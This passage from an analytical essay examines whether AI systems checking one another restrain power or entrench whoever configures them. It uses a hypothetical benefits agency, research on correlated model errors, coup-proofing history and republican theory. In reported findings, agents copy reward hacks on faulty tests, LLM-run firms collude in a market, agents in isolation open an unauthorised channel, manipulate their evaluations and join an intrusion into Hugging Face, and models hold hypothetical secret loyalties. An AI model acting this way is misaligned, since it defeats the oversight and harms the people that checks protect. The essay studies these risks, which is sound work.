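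Checkers that anticipate the second vote can defeat the director's plan. Suppose the director wants payments to stop and therefore schedules continuing against suspending first. The hardship checker can predict that continuing would win this vote and then lose to stopping, which it ranks last. It does better to vote for suspending, its second choice. Suspending then wins the first vote and beats stopping in the second. But a director who expects all three checkers to reason this way can still get payments stopped by scheduling suspending against stopping first. The law checker would vote for stopping anyway. The facts checker prefers suspending, but it can predict that suspending would then lose to continuing, which it ranks last, so it votes for stopping too. Stopping then beats continuing in the second vote. Strategic voting therefore changes which order the director needs, and the director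 has to predict how the checkers will vote as well as what they prefer.

A more serious limit is that circles may be uncommon. If each of three voters ranked three options at random, one in eighteen combinations of rankings would produce a circle. An option that beats each of the others head to head wins whatever the order of the votes, as long as everyone votes sincerely. AgentCity avoids sequences by having its agents rank all proposals at once. In a circle of three, however, each proposal wins one comparison, so the tie-breaking rule that Ruan and Zhang chose would decide the winner.

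### Mistakes that AI checkers share

The first calculation depends heavily on whether the checkers make their mistakes independently, and there is a good deal of evidence that current AI models don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

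Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. If one model underrates an applicant, the next may make the same mistake.

Newer and stronger models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors always coincide. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

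By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For these three judges, that is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that level of correlation the figure can't exceed 2.6. On one of Kohli's tests, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. The majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

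In the simplest model of a 0.56 correlation, the agency's three checkers all succeed or all fail together in 56% of cases and err independently in the rest. The miss rate is then 11.6% if one objection suffices, 15.8% if it takes two and 32.7% if it takes three. Hossain and colleagues measured judgements about chatbot responses, not benefit claims, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the change matters. With independent checkers, requiring three objections let through about sixty times as many wrongful stops as requiring one. Here it lets through fewer than three times as many. When errors overlap, the number of objections required matters less and the choice of checkers matters more, because even a rule requiring only one objection misses more than a tenth of the wrongful stops.

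Whoever chooses the models has a real decision to make, because no single mixture is best for every purpose. Buying from several companies, the natural remedy for shared errors, may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Mixing strong models with weaker, openly available ones did help. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information, from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. On the same test, however, the majority verdict of the three leading models alone was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed panel of eleven (91.5%). The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

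People may make better checkers than AI models in that they are less likely to share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and by models from Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. The AI models compared are now old, but the results of Hossain and colleagues give little reason to expect newer ones to differ much.

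A poor voting rule can also waste a panel's knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, well below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could easily outvote the rest. Letting a lone dissenter hold up a decision would preserve more of that knowledge. But nobody knows in advance which dissenters are right, so this rule has the drawback given in the last column of the first table.

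There is also evidence that AI judges favor models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the more a model's answers resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company.

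That favouritism would matter in the benefits agency, where every checker except the law checker comes from the company that made the proposing system. It takes two objections to hold up a stop, so at least one of that company's own checkers has to object.

### The same models under different rules

None of this shows that changing the rules changes how AI agents behave. The most direct test is the market experiment by Pierucci and colleagues. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products over many rounds. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival.

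Pierucci and colleagues ran this market under three regimes, 90 times each. In the first, the models tried to maximise profit. The second added a written ban on collusion to their instructions. The third had an enforcement system that monitored market shares and output and could warn a firm, fine it 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with enforcement. Average collusion fell in all six combinations of models.

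The third regime is based on the reasoning that a firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if *pS* is at least as large as Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. The firm controls its own conduct but none of these three quantities. Whoever writes the public manifest of penalties sets *S* directly and influences *p* through the rules for detection, and so can decide whether collusion is profitable.

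Two features of the experiment make its result look somewhat better than it is. The enforcement system punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored collusion by the same two measures, so the models may have learned to avoid that pattern rather than collusion itself. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by about 16% compared with the market without rules, which fits a real drop in collusion, although the fines account for some of it. The researchers also chose their rules by trying several candidates, keeping those that reduced severe collusion, and fixing the winner before the final runs. Someone configuring the system with other aims could search the same way for rules that spare a favoured firm.

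The market was a test of how rules affect the agents being checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents affect one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade tricking the test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

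Agents seldom cheated alone. In one set of experiments, they formed networks of 256 in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Over the following rounds, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference may not be entirely due to the neighbours, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. Cheating reached 30% of the agents after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. This comparison is a proper experiment, since Vaid decided which networks got warnings.

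The results with an AI reviewer matter most for step 3. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Leaving the rejected work on display undid much of the benefit of the reviewer's checks. Timing also mattered. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that was unmarked in the record, but 82% did so if it had already been marked as accepted. A director can therefore affect how many agents copy a cheat by choosing whether objections arrive before or after a decision is logged.

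But the choice of model can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them concerned programming. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If checkers were as reliable as Claude was here, the sceptic's reply would have some force, at least against this kind of failure. The agency's claimants would then depend on the director to buy and keep such checkers.

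### What a configurer cannot foresee

Some of the same evidence suggests that configurers have less power than the calculations imply. In the Cournot market, the written ban on collusion had the opposite of its intended effect on one model. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, average collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4.

OpenAI meant about 1,200 AI agents to work in isolation during its internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. They organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

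Theory can mislead a configurer too. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated an economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley, trade to brew beer, and decide how much to give to humans. An agent that keeps more beer can expand faster, so generous agents are at a disadvantage. One possible remedy is for them to trade only with agents that follow the same strict policy. A mathematical model of a very large population, with newcomers appearing rarely, predicted that this policy would last. In the simulation, it lasted longer than plain generosity but then collapsed more steeply than a milder version. A second model, with a finite population and a steady supply of newcomers, explained the collapse by showing that strict agents have few partners left to trade with once they are in the minority. Agents that shared and enforced only while they had a large majority did better.

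Yet a director who wants to weaken the checks needs less foresight than one who wants to strengthen them, and can be fairly sure of succeeding. If the agency's three checkers go on objecting as before, requiring more objections can never make them catch more wrongful stops, whatever their abilities and however their errors overlap. A checker denied a file will also miss what is in it. It is much harder to predict what will strengthen the checks, as the Cournot researchers' trials of candidate rules and Chassang's failed prediction both illustrate, so a director who wants to do that may have to experiment.

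Törnberg proposes doing such experiments systematically, by placing matched populations of AI agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules and comparing the results. Researchers might compare reviewers who work independently with reviewers who deliberate, or vary several rules at once to see how the rules interact. This is far easier with AI agents than with human societies, where the people and their histories differ along with the rules. To illustrate how such a test could run, Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers with machine-readable rules and a public log of its decisions. It has not yet produced the kind of comparison he proposes. He also warns that experiments can establish whether agents keep to their given objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

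## Rival checks as a way to rule

Rivalry among AI systems that check one another can make the person who controls them more secure. "Divide and rule" began as advice to rulers. If it works on machines as it does on people, rival checks could restrain every AI system involved and still strengthen the person who configures them.

### A stag hunt with a third party

In *Divide and Conquer* (2009), the law professors Posner, Spier and Vermeule treat the maxim as a label for a family of related tactics, which they sort using two standard games. One is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

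The same situation could arise at the benefits agency. Suppose the two companies that supply its checkers both learn that the director has been deleting objections from the log, and each must decide whether to tell the legislature. If both do, the legislature acts, and the fairer contracts that follow are worth $4 million to each company. A company that speaks alone isn't believed and loses its contract. A company that stays quiet keeps a contract worth $3 million, whatever the other does.

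| Payoffs in $ million (A, B) | B speaks | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps quiet | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If each company expects the other to speak, both will, and the same is true of silence. In either case, neither gains by changing course alone. A company that thinks its rival will speak with probability *p* can expect a payoff of 4*p* from speaking and 3 from silence, so it speaks only if *p* is at least 75%.

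The director doesn't play this game but would lose the job if the companies cooperated. Posner and colleagues study tactics for third parties in that position, including sabotaging communication, imposing penalties and paying bribes. All three would work with these payoffs. A clause forbidding the companies to discuss the agency with each other doesn't change the payoffs, but if both companies put *p* at 70%, neither can now find out that the other feels the same, so both keep quiet. A penalty of $500,000 for disclosure raises the confidence each company needs from 75% to 87.5%, and any penalty above $1 million makes silence the better choice at any level of confidence.

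Bribery can be cheaper still. The director needs to persuade only one company, since the other won't speak alone, and may not have to pay even that one. Suppose the director promises B a bonus of $2 million if A speaks and B doesn't. If A speaks, B now earns 5 by keeping quiet and 4 by speaking. If A keeps quiet, B earns 3 by keeping quiet and nothing by speaking. B therefore keeps quiet whatever A does. A expects this and keeps quiet too, so the director never has to pay the bonus.

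The other game is an indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other. Cooperation can last only because a traitor loses the benefit of later rounds. If betrayal earns 6 once, cooperation earns 4 a round and mutual betrayal earns 3, the threat of ending cooperation for good is enough when the chance of another round is at least (6 − 4)/(6 − 3), or two-thirds. A director who can replace any checker at thirty days' notice can push the chance below that. Cooperation may fail even in long relationships. Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012) analyses leaders who take from some subjects and share the proceeds with others to buy their support, and shows that in theory repetition may have only a limited effect.

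Dividing people can benefit others. Posner and colleagues apply their analysis of divide and conquer to imperialism, antitrust law and the separation of powers, and consider when the tactic raises or lowers social welfare. Consumers gain when firms fail to fix prices, and the enforcement system in the Cournot experiment divided two would-be colluders in this way. The proposal to have AI systems check one another is also a case of divide and conquer. Humanity is the third party that two very capable systems might harm if they joined forces.

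The difficulty is that people have different interests. The director and the claimants both gain if the checkers do not hide faults in the system that proposes the stops, but only the director gains if the companies behind the checkers cannot work together to report the director.

### Rulers who divided their own forces

Dictators have tried using rival checks to control their armies, and their record is the nearest thing to a test of whether the method works. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from military coups. In all three countries, rulers gave the most important posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one and kept several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported to the leadership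 separately. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with many sellers of security and "a single demanding buyer".

Iraq's government learned the danger of relying on a single security service in June 1973, when its only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew it despite poor organisation and little political support. It then created more agencies. The Republican Guard, a second army, grew so much during the war with Iran that it had to recruit well beyond Saddam Hussein's home town. After the 1991 Gulf War, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard to protect itself from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

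Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, when Hafez al-Asad took power, and none in the following three decades. It came closest to another in early 1984, while Asad was recovering from an illness. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, the largest force in Damascus, and seemed to want the presidency. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard. After a standoff of more than a month, Rifaat backed down. He ended up in exile in Geneva, and Asad reduced the core of his force to a regular army division on regular pay.

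Dividing an army also weakens it. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt gave its new Soviet tanks to the brigades that would lead the attack. Syria gave its new Soviet tanks to units it held back, including Asad's guards, so the divisions that made the first assault got none. The political scientist Brenton Kenkel also disputes the idea that divide and rule obviously benefits the ruler. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, has described his model of a conqueror extracting tribute.

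Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how many rulers did the same things and fell. (Iraq's regime fell to an American-led invasion in 2003 and Syria's to rebels in 2024, but neither fell to its own officers.) De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, made a broader comparison, using data on security forces across countries and over time, together with sixteen case studies. Rulers who used this strategy, which she calls counterbalancing, faced as many coup attempts as others did, but those attempts were less likely to succeed.

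Counterbalancing worked mainly because it gave some soldiers an incentive to resist a coup. A presidential guard, for example, can expect a new government to demote or disband it. De Bruin found that this incentive mattered more than the trouble plotters had in coordinating with separate forces, which is the problem the stag hunt describes.

Creating another security force also raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that new militias and intelligence services increased the risk, while presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. Armed counterweights also made it more likely that a coup attempt would turn into a civil war. The book contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its 1965 coup, which became a war.

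These comparisons do not establish causation. A ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a new force, so the threat may explain the force rather than the reverse, and De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on research that finds timing essential to a dictator's success in dividing the army, which makes it even harder to compare rulers who divided the army with rulers who didn't. The benefit to rulers may also be temporary. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that rulers who gained extra years in power still faced a high risk of being overthrown in one.

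Counterbalancing is dangerous for rulers largely because military officers resent a rival force. If AI agents have no ambitions of their own, as Shariff maintains, a configurer could set them against one another without provoking anybody, and dividing and ruling would be easier than it has ever been. If the agents do acquire goals that nobody intended, the configurer faces a risk more like a dictator's, and the public has a stronger reason to want the systems divided.

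### What Madison added

*The Federalist No. 51* relies on the same view of human motives. Madison, its probable author, observes that people already set offices to check each other in "all the subordinate distributions of power", and argues that the supreme powers of the state need the same device. Checks between subordinate offices benefit a superior who arranges them and is not subject to them, as when a minister has two departments audit each other. Nobody holds that position at the top of Madison's government. Congress can refuse the president money, the president can veto what Congress passes, and neither can dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling.

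For this to work, each branch needs "a will of its own", so Madison wants its members to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. If this principle were followed strictly, the people would choose all three branches through separate channels. He allows an exception for judges, because they need unusual qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also admits that the branches cannot be equally strong. The legislature naturally predominates in a republic, so he would split it into two chambers, elected differently and with as little connection as possible.

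Asad's security agencies had the means and good reasons to resist one another, but none had a lawful way to act against Asad. According to one account that Quinlivan quotes, only three or four security chiefs were even allowed to telephone him. The agencies' only recourse was a coup, which the arrangement was designed to defeat.

The contrast gives a test for any arrangement of checks: whether at least one checker has the mandate, information and means to act against the configurer. The means must include the ability to keep operating after the attempt, so a checker lacks them if the configurer can switch it off after reading its first report.

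### Two versions of the benefits agency

The agency fails this test because none of its three checkers reviews the memos the director uses to rewrite the arrangement. We will call this the closed version.

An open version differs only in that each memo changing the arrangement also goes to the law checker, which compares it with the benefits statute. If the checker finds a conflict, the memo has no effect until an outside tribunal rules. The director cannot replace the law checker or end this review without the tribunal's consent.

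On an ordinary night, nobody could tell the two apart. Both let through the same share of wrongful stops, so an auditor who measured accuracy would rate them the same.

Suppose the director, short of money, writes a memo requiring three objections instead of two to delay a stop. In the closed version, the memo takes effect at once, and on the earlier figures for independent checkers, 488 of every 1,000 wrongful stops get through instead of 104. In the open version, the law checker objects that the statute entitles claimants to an effective review, and the memo can't take effect until the tribunal rules. If the tribunal upholds the objection, 384 more of every 1,000 households facing a wrongful stop keep their money than under the memo.

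Each part of the channel is useless without the others. If the memos never reach the law checker, its mandate to review them has no effect. If its findings only go into a log, the director can read them and proceed anyway. If the director can still replace it at thirty days' notice, the next law checker may object less.

Even the complete channel leaves the director some freedom, because a memo can be harsh and still comply with the statute. The director might also get the same result without a memo, for instance by asking the vendor to tighten the definition of hardship in a routine software update. Whoever appoints the tribunal may also influence its decisions.

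### Rivals with one master

An arrangement can pass the test on paper but fail it in practice if the rivals secretly answer to the same person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. One danger they describe is a secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution but advances the interests of one person or a few. They present this as a risk to prepare for, not something that has already happened.

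Secret loyalties would remove the protection De Bruin found most important, some forces' readiness to resist. A city might have AI systems for its police, guard and army, each from a different supplier, and the systems might compete for budgets and report one another's faults every week. If all three systems had the same hidden principal, none would resist when that principal moved against the government.

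Ruling groups have hidden a common loyalty before. In the 1970s, so many of Iraq's leaders came from Saddam Hussein's home town of Tikrit that the regime grew embarrassed. Quinlivan recounts that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe, clan or place of origin. The public lost its simplest way of seeing who was connected to whom, but the party's files still recorded everyone's tribe, and Saddam used them to put trusted associates in key positions.

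Hidden loyalty is harder to find than the errors that AI models share, because those errors show up in ordinary tests. Systems with a common master could disagree on most questions and agree only when the master's interests were at stake, so frequent disagreement would be weak evidence that they were independent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and spreading access to the most capable systems among several parties. In the open agency, an outside auditor might send the law checker unlawful memos that favour the director and see whether it objects. Even if the checker objected every time, it may have done so only because it recognised the memos as tests.

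### Whether divided checkers are better than none

A defender of rival checks can accept everything so far and still prefer the closed agency to a single AI system that stops payments with no review. Under that system, all 1,000 households facing a wrongful stop would lose their payments. The closed agency saves 896 of them if the checkers err independently, and about 842 if their errors overlap as much as in the simple model based on Hossain and colleagues' figures. Those households benefit even though the director is free to rewrite the rules. If no open version is available, claimants have good reason to accept the closed one.

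The strength of this reply depends on what the rivals compete to provide. In the closed agency, they look for mistakes that hurt claimants. Iraq's security agencies competed to find disloyalty by recruiting informers throughout the population. Quinlivan thinks that having several competing agencies helped keep them loyal and active. More rivalry of that kind meant closer surveillance of ordinary Iraqis. A director could move the closed agency in that direction without removing any checkers, by renewing the contracts of the vendors that found the most grounds for stopping payments.

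Madison considered a version of the same reply, that an authority independent of both sides, such as a hereditary or self-appointed government, can protect a minority from an unjust majority. He called this "a precarious security" because such an authority may side with the majority as easily as with the minority, and may turn on both. The closed agency's claimants are in that position, because the checkers protect them from the proposing system's mistakes only as long as the director wants them to, and the director can end the arrangement overnight with a memo.

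## Whether power over the set-up is domination

In steps 2 to 4 of the objection, a configurer largely decides whom the checks protect, and some people have no control over that choice. Step 5 is the conclusion that the configurer dominates those people.

That conclusion follows only if three more things are true: taking away someone's protection counts as interfering with them, the choices at stake are among the basic liberties, and the configurer knows that it has the power. All three hold in the closed version of the benefits agency, where the director can rewrite everything by memo. The director runs both the system that stops the payments and the checks on it, a household may lose its home as a result, and the director almost certainly knows what a memo does. Whether all three hold for other configurers needs closer inspection.

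### Three kinds of power

Pettit distinguishes three ways a state could dominate its citizens. It has corralling power if it can force people to live under it or stop them leaving, discriminatory power if it can treat like cases differently, and discretionary power if it must treat everyone alike but can impose whatever uniform laws it wants. A configurer can have the same powers on a smaller scale.

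Corralling power is the least obvious of these powers in the agency. Claimants have nowhere else to go, but the director did not cause that. Pettit similarly argues that everybody has to live under some state, and that this is a fact of history rather than a sign of any particular state's power. A state corrals its citizens when it closes an exit. So if claimants may ask for a caseworker to decide their case without any AI system, and the director can abolish that option by memo, the director has corralling power over them.

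Discriminatory power is easier to spot. The director has it if a memo can switch off the hardship checker for one district, or for single men under thirty. The traditional remedy is the rule of law, which requires rules to be general in wording, fairly stable, consistent across offices, and clear enough for people to know and follow. Nothing holds the director's memos to these standards, and even a rule that met them could fall mainly on one group. The vendor's default for missing data applies to every file in the agency, but it hurts only families with incomplete records.

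Now suppose a statute makes the director publish every memo and apply it to all claimants alike. The director could still require three objections instead of two, and many more wrongful stops would get through. Although that memo would single nobody out, the director would be using discretionary power, which Pettit says should be under popular control through elections and contestation. Claimants have almost no such control over the director.

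This limits what AI systems could achieve by checking one another. They could supply some of the separate centres of power that help enforce the rule of law. An extra checker might compare the director's memos and report any that treated two districts differently. But it could not work out how many objections the agency ought to require, because that depends on how much delay the public will accept to prevent a wrongful stop. Whoever sets that number would keep this discretionary power even if the rival checkers were flawless.

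### The tough-luck test

Citizens disagree, so popular control cannot mean that each of them gets the laws they want. Pettit therefore uses the tough-luck test to judge when people who lose a public decision are still free. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near someone's home. The system passes the test if the unhappy neighbours have good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, meaning that it did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference towards them. They have good reason to think so if citizens share adequate control of the system on equal terms and the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway.

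Like the eyeball test, this test concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings. The system does not fail just because the neighbours wrongly suspect a vendetta. It can pass even if some officials were hostile, provided the decision would have been the same without their hostility. The neighbours may also go on campaigning against the prison, because tough luck does not oblige anyone to keep quiet.

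It was ordinary bad luck that the claimant shared a name with the stranger whose wages ended up in her file. But the facts checker caught the mistake, and her payment stopped only because the director had chosen to require two objections and to let the law checker read only a summary. In the closed agency, she has no good reason to put those choices down to tough luck. The director may have wanted to spare overloaded caseworkers, or may not care what happens to claimants, since an indifferent director could have issued the same memo. No shared procedure would have produced the rule regardless of the director's motives.

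An elected legislature could adopt the same two-objection rule after public hearings at which claimants' groups and caseworkers both speak, and a court could review it. The claimant would still lose her payment through the same mistake. She would still have a complaint about her own file, and a decent system would let her correct it quickly. But she would now have reason to regard the rule as tough luck, even though she would be no better off financially. In the open agency, where a tribunal can block memos that conflict with the statute, her position is somewhere in between. She can rule out unlawful hostility, but a harsh, lawful memo might still come from a director who does not care.

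The test is harder to apply than the example suggests, because a claimant can rarely know what a properly working system would have decided. Pettit does not settle whether real institutions could pass the test.

### Degrees of contestability

The ability to contest a configurer's decisions is a matter of degree, because almost any claimant can at least write to a newspaper. In the closed agency, people have no formal channel and can only rely on the press, protest or a sympathetic official.

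An agency could also have a complaints office that accepts submissions on every memo and answers them within thirty days but cannot change any memo. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, compares this kind of openness to a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but they still cannot make him serve their interests. Maas has the same doubt about developers who invite the public to help design an AI system but remain free to ignore the advice. In Maas's phrase, the public lacks "participation teeth". A complaints office of this kind still has some use, because its answers may help journalists and legislators.

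A channel whose rules the configurer can rewrite is much harder to recognise as defective. Suppose a tribunal can strike down the director's memos and has ruled for claimants in eight cases out of ten, but the director can change by memo who may apply, the deadline and the fee. Anyone who counted its rulings would call it effective, but that may be only because the director has not yet minded losing. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that control must protect people whatever the powerful party comes to want. This tribunal will protect claimants only until the director wants to win badly enough to change its rules.

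The tribunal protects claimants from everyday mistakes far better than the complaints office does. Neither protects them from a sufficiently determined director, who can push any memo through. Making the rules slower to change would help to some degree. If changing the tribunal's rules required six months' notice and published reasons, the director could not use a change to win a case already under way, and would no longer be acting quite at will.

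### What writers on AI say about developers

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, distinguishes the people who shape an AI system (its developers and the organisations that deploy it) from the people it affects. The argument starts from the social theorist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that if one agent needs another to do something in order to reach a goal, the second has power over the first. Someone who wants a loan needs the bank's approval, and if the bank relies on a scoring system, the applicant depends on whoever built and runs that system.

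The power described so far becomes domination to the extent that nobody can hold the shapers to account. Maas thinks they often escape accountability because learning systems behave in ways their designers did not specify and opaque systems hide the grounds for a decision. In this part of the argument, Maas claims only a potential for domination. Its degree depends on whether the applicant could go to another bank, how much the loan matters to them, and whether someone at the bank answers for the results.

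Maas later makes the broader claim that the root of the problem is innovators' freedom to release new products before any law covers them. On this view, potential successful innovators dominate everyone in a digital society, even people whom no unregulated product has reached yet, because the next one might. Pettit's distinction between an actual power and the mere possibility of one gives a good reason to reject this view. The next successful innovator is only a possibility, which people should worry about in proportion to its likelihood, whereas a company that can already alter a system they depend on has actual power over them.

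The same distinction helps with a case closer to the benefits agency. In the Netherlands, as Maas recounts, biased training data made a childcare benefits system more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. Maas asks whether native Dutch parents subject to the system would also have been dominated. If officials could change its settings more or less at will, Pettit would have to say yes, because the native parents were in the same officials' power even though they were much less likely to be harmed.

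Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology executives can use social media and advertising to influence what users think, and even how they vote, without answering to them. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton allows that this may have been reasonable, but objects to a private company deciding who could be on a ballot. Some of his examples are weaker. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. He has adjusted his behaviour to an algorithm, but no basic liberty is at stake. Hamilton also tends to treat the algorithm itself as the dominating party. The charge of domination fits the executives better, because domination requires an agent that knows its own power.

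Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, two philosophers whom Hamilton discusses, expect automation to reduce domination in the right conditions, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and are not affected by hunger or wounded pride. This helps a claimant whom a caseworker dislikes, but the caseworker's discretion passes to whoever writes the rules. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and require that citizens have equal influence over the officials who use an algorithm, so that it doesn't merely transmit its creators' will.

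### Distance and goodwill

Loan scores and news feeds act on people directly, whereas a checker acts on another system. A configurer can therefore reply that it does not act on anyone directly. This reply fails in the agency, because the director also controls the system that stops the payments. It is more plausible for the labour department that audits a company's hiring algorithm for bias by sex and race, but not by age. When the algorithm marks down a man of sixty, the company rejects him, and the department only fails to prevent it. Maas counts withholding help that one could give as a form of interference, but Pettit's definition does not include it.

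Lovett and Pettit discuss a comparable case from American slavery. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain slavery and shared responsibility for it, but the master was still the one who dominated the slave. By that reasoning, the department helps the company to dominate older applicants without dominating them itself.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley and a critic of republicanism, argues that anyone who checks a power can also use it, by lifting the check. His argument brings the department closer to the harm. Pettit denies that it applies to a whole people, because citizens who share a plan for restraining their government need not share one for ceasing to restrain it. A department or a company, however, can make such a plan whenever it likes. Suppose the department's auditor does cover age, and the department knows that the company will reject older applicants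 as soon as the auditor stops covering it. The department can then get those applicants rejected by dropping age from the audit. If it has no idea what the company would do, dropping age only exposes them to the company's power. Distance from the harm therefore defeats the charge of domination against some configurers, but not against one that can lift a check at will and knows what will follow.

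Goodwill is a worse defence. Imagine a company that promises never to weaken its checks and keeps the promise for ten years. Pettit would say that people have reason to be concerned both that the company might use its power and that it has the power at all. Ten good years make the company less likely to use the power, but it still has it. The company might also point to the benefits of its checks. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers whether benefits or merit could make a state legitimate, and argues that only control by the people keeps them free of domination.

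*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) describes a case that critics of republicanism designed to make this view look absurd. A gentle giant could do as he pleased with a community but has no wish to, and exiles himself to a nearby hill. Most republicans conclude that he still dominates the community. Readers who find this hard to believe may think that only the likelihood of interference matters, and they will give more weight to the company's record. But unlike the giant, who keeps away from the community, the company runs the checks every day, and people's jobs or payments depend on them. Its goodwill would reduce domination if it led the company to give up some power, for instance by signing a contract that let an outside body veto changes. The contract would then protect people even if the goodwill ran out.

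### Switching and the law

Suppose an online marketplace uses several AI systems to check one another before it suspends a seller. If the seller can move to another marketplace in an afternoon and keep her customers, the first marketplace has little power over her. Being able to leave this easily is a good answer to the charge of domination, and sometimes a complete one.

The freedom to switch reduces domination but does not always end it. Leaving may be too difficult. Hamilton points out that to avoid advertisements based on the data Google collects, people would have to disconnect almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Switching also achieves little if the alternatives rely on similar models, which may all make the same mistake about the same person. Sometimes, as in the benefits agency, the customer who can switch is not the person at risk. Hamilton adds that people who leave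 a platform still live under the politicians its remaining users help to elect.

Law can also defeat the charge of domination. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being there. But a law often fixes some settings and leaves others open. Suppose a statute forbids the agency to require more than two objections. With independent checkers, the director could choose a rule that missed between 8 and 488 of every 1,000 wrongful stops before the statute, which lowers the maximum to 104. The number of households whose payments depend on this choice falls from 480 to 96, so the statute removes four-fifths of the director's power over this setting. The director can still decide what the law checker reads.

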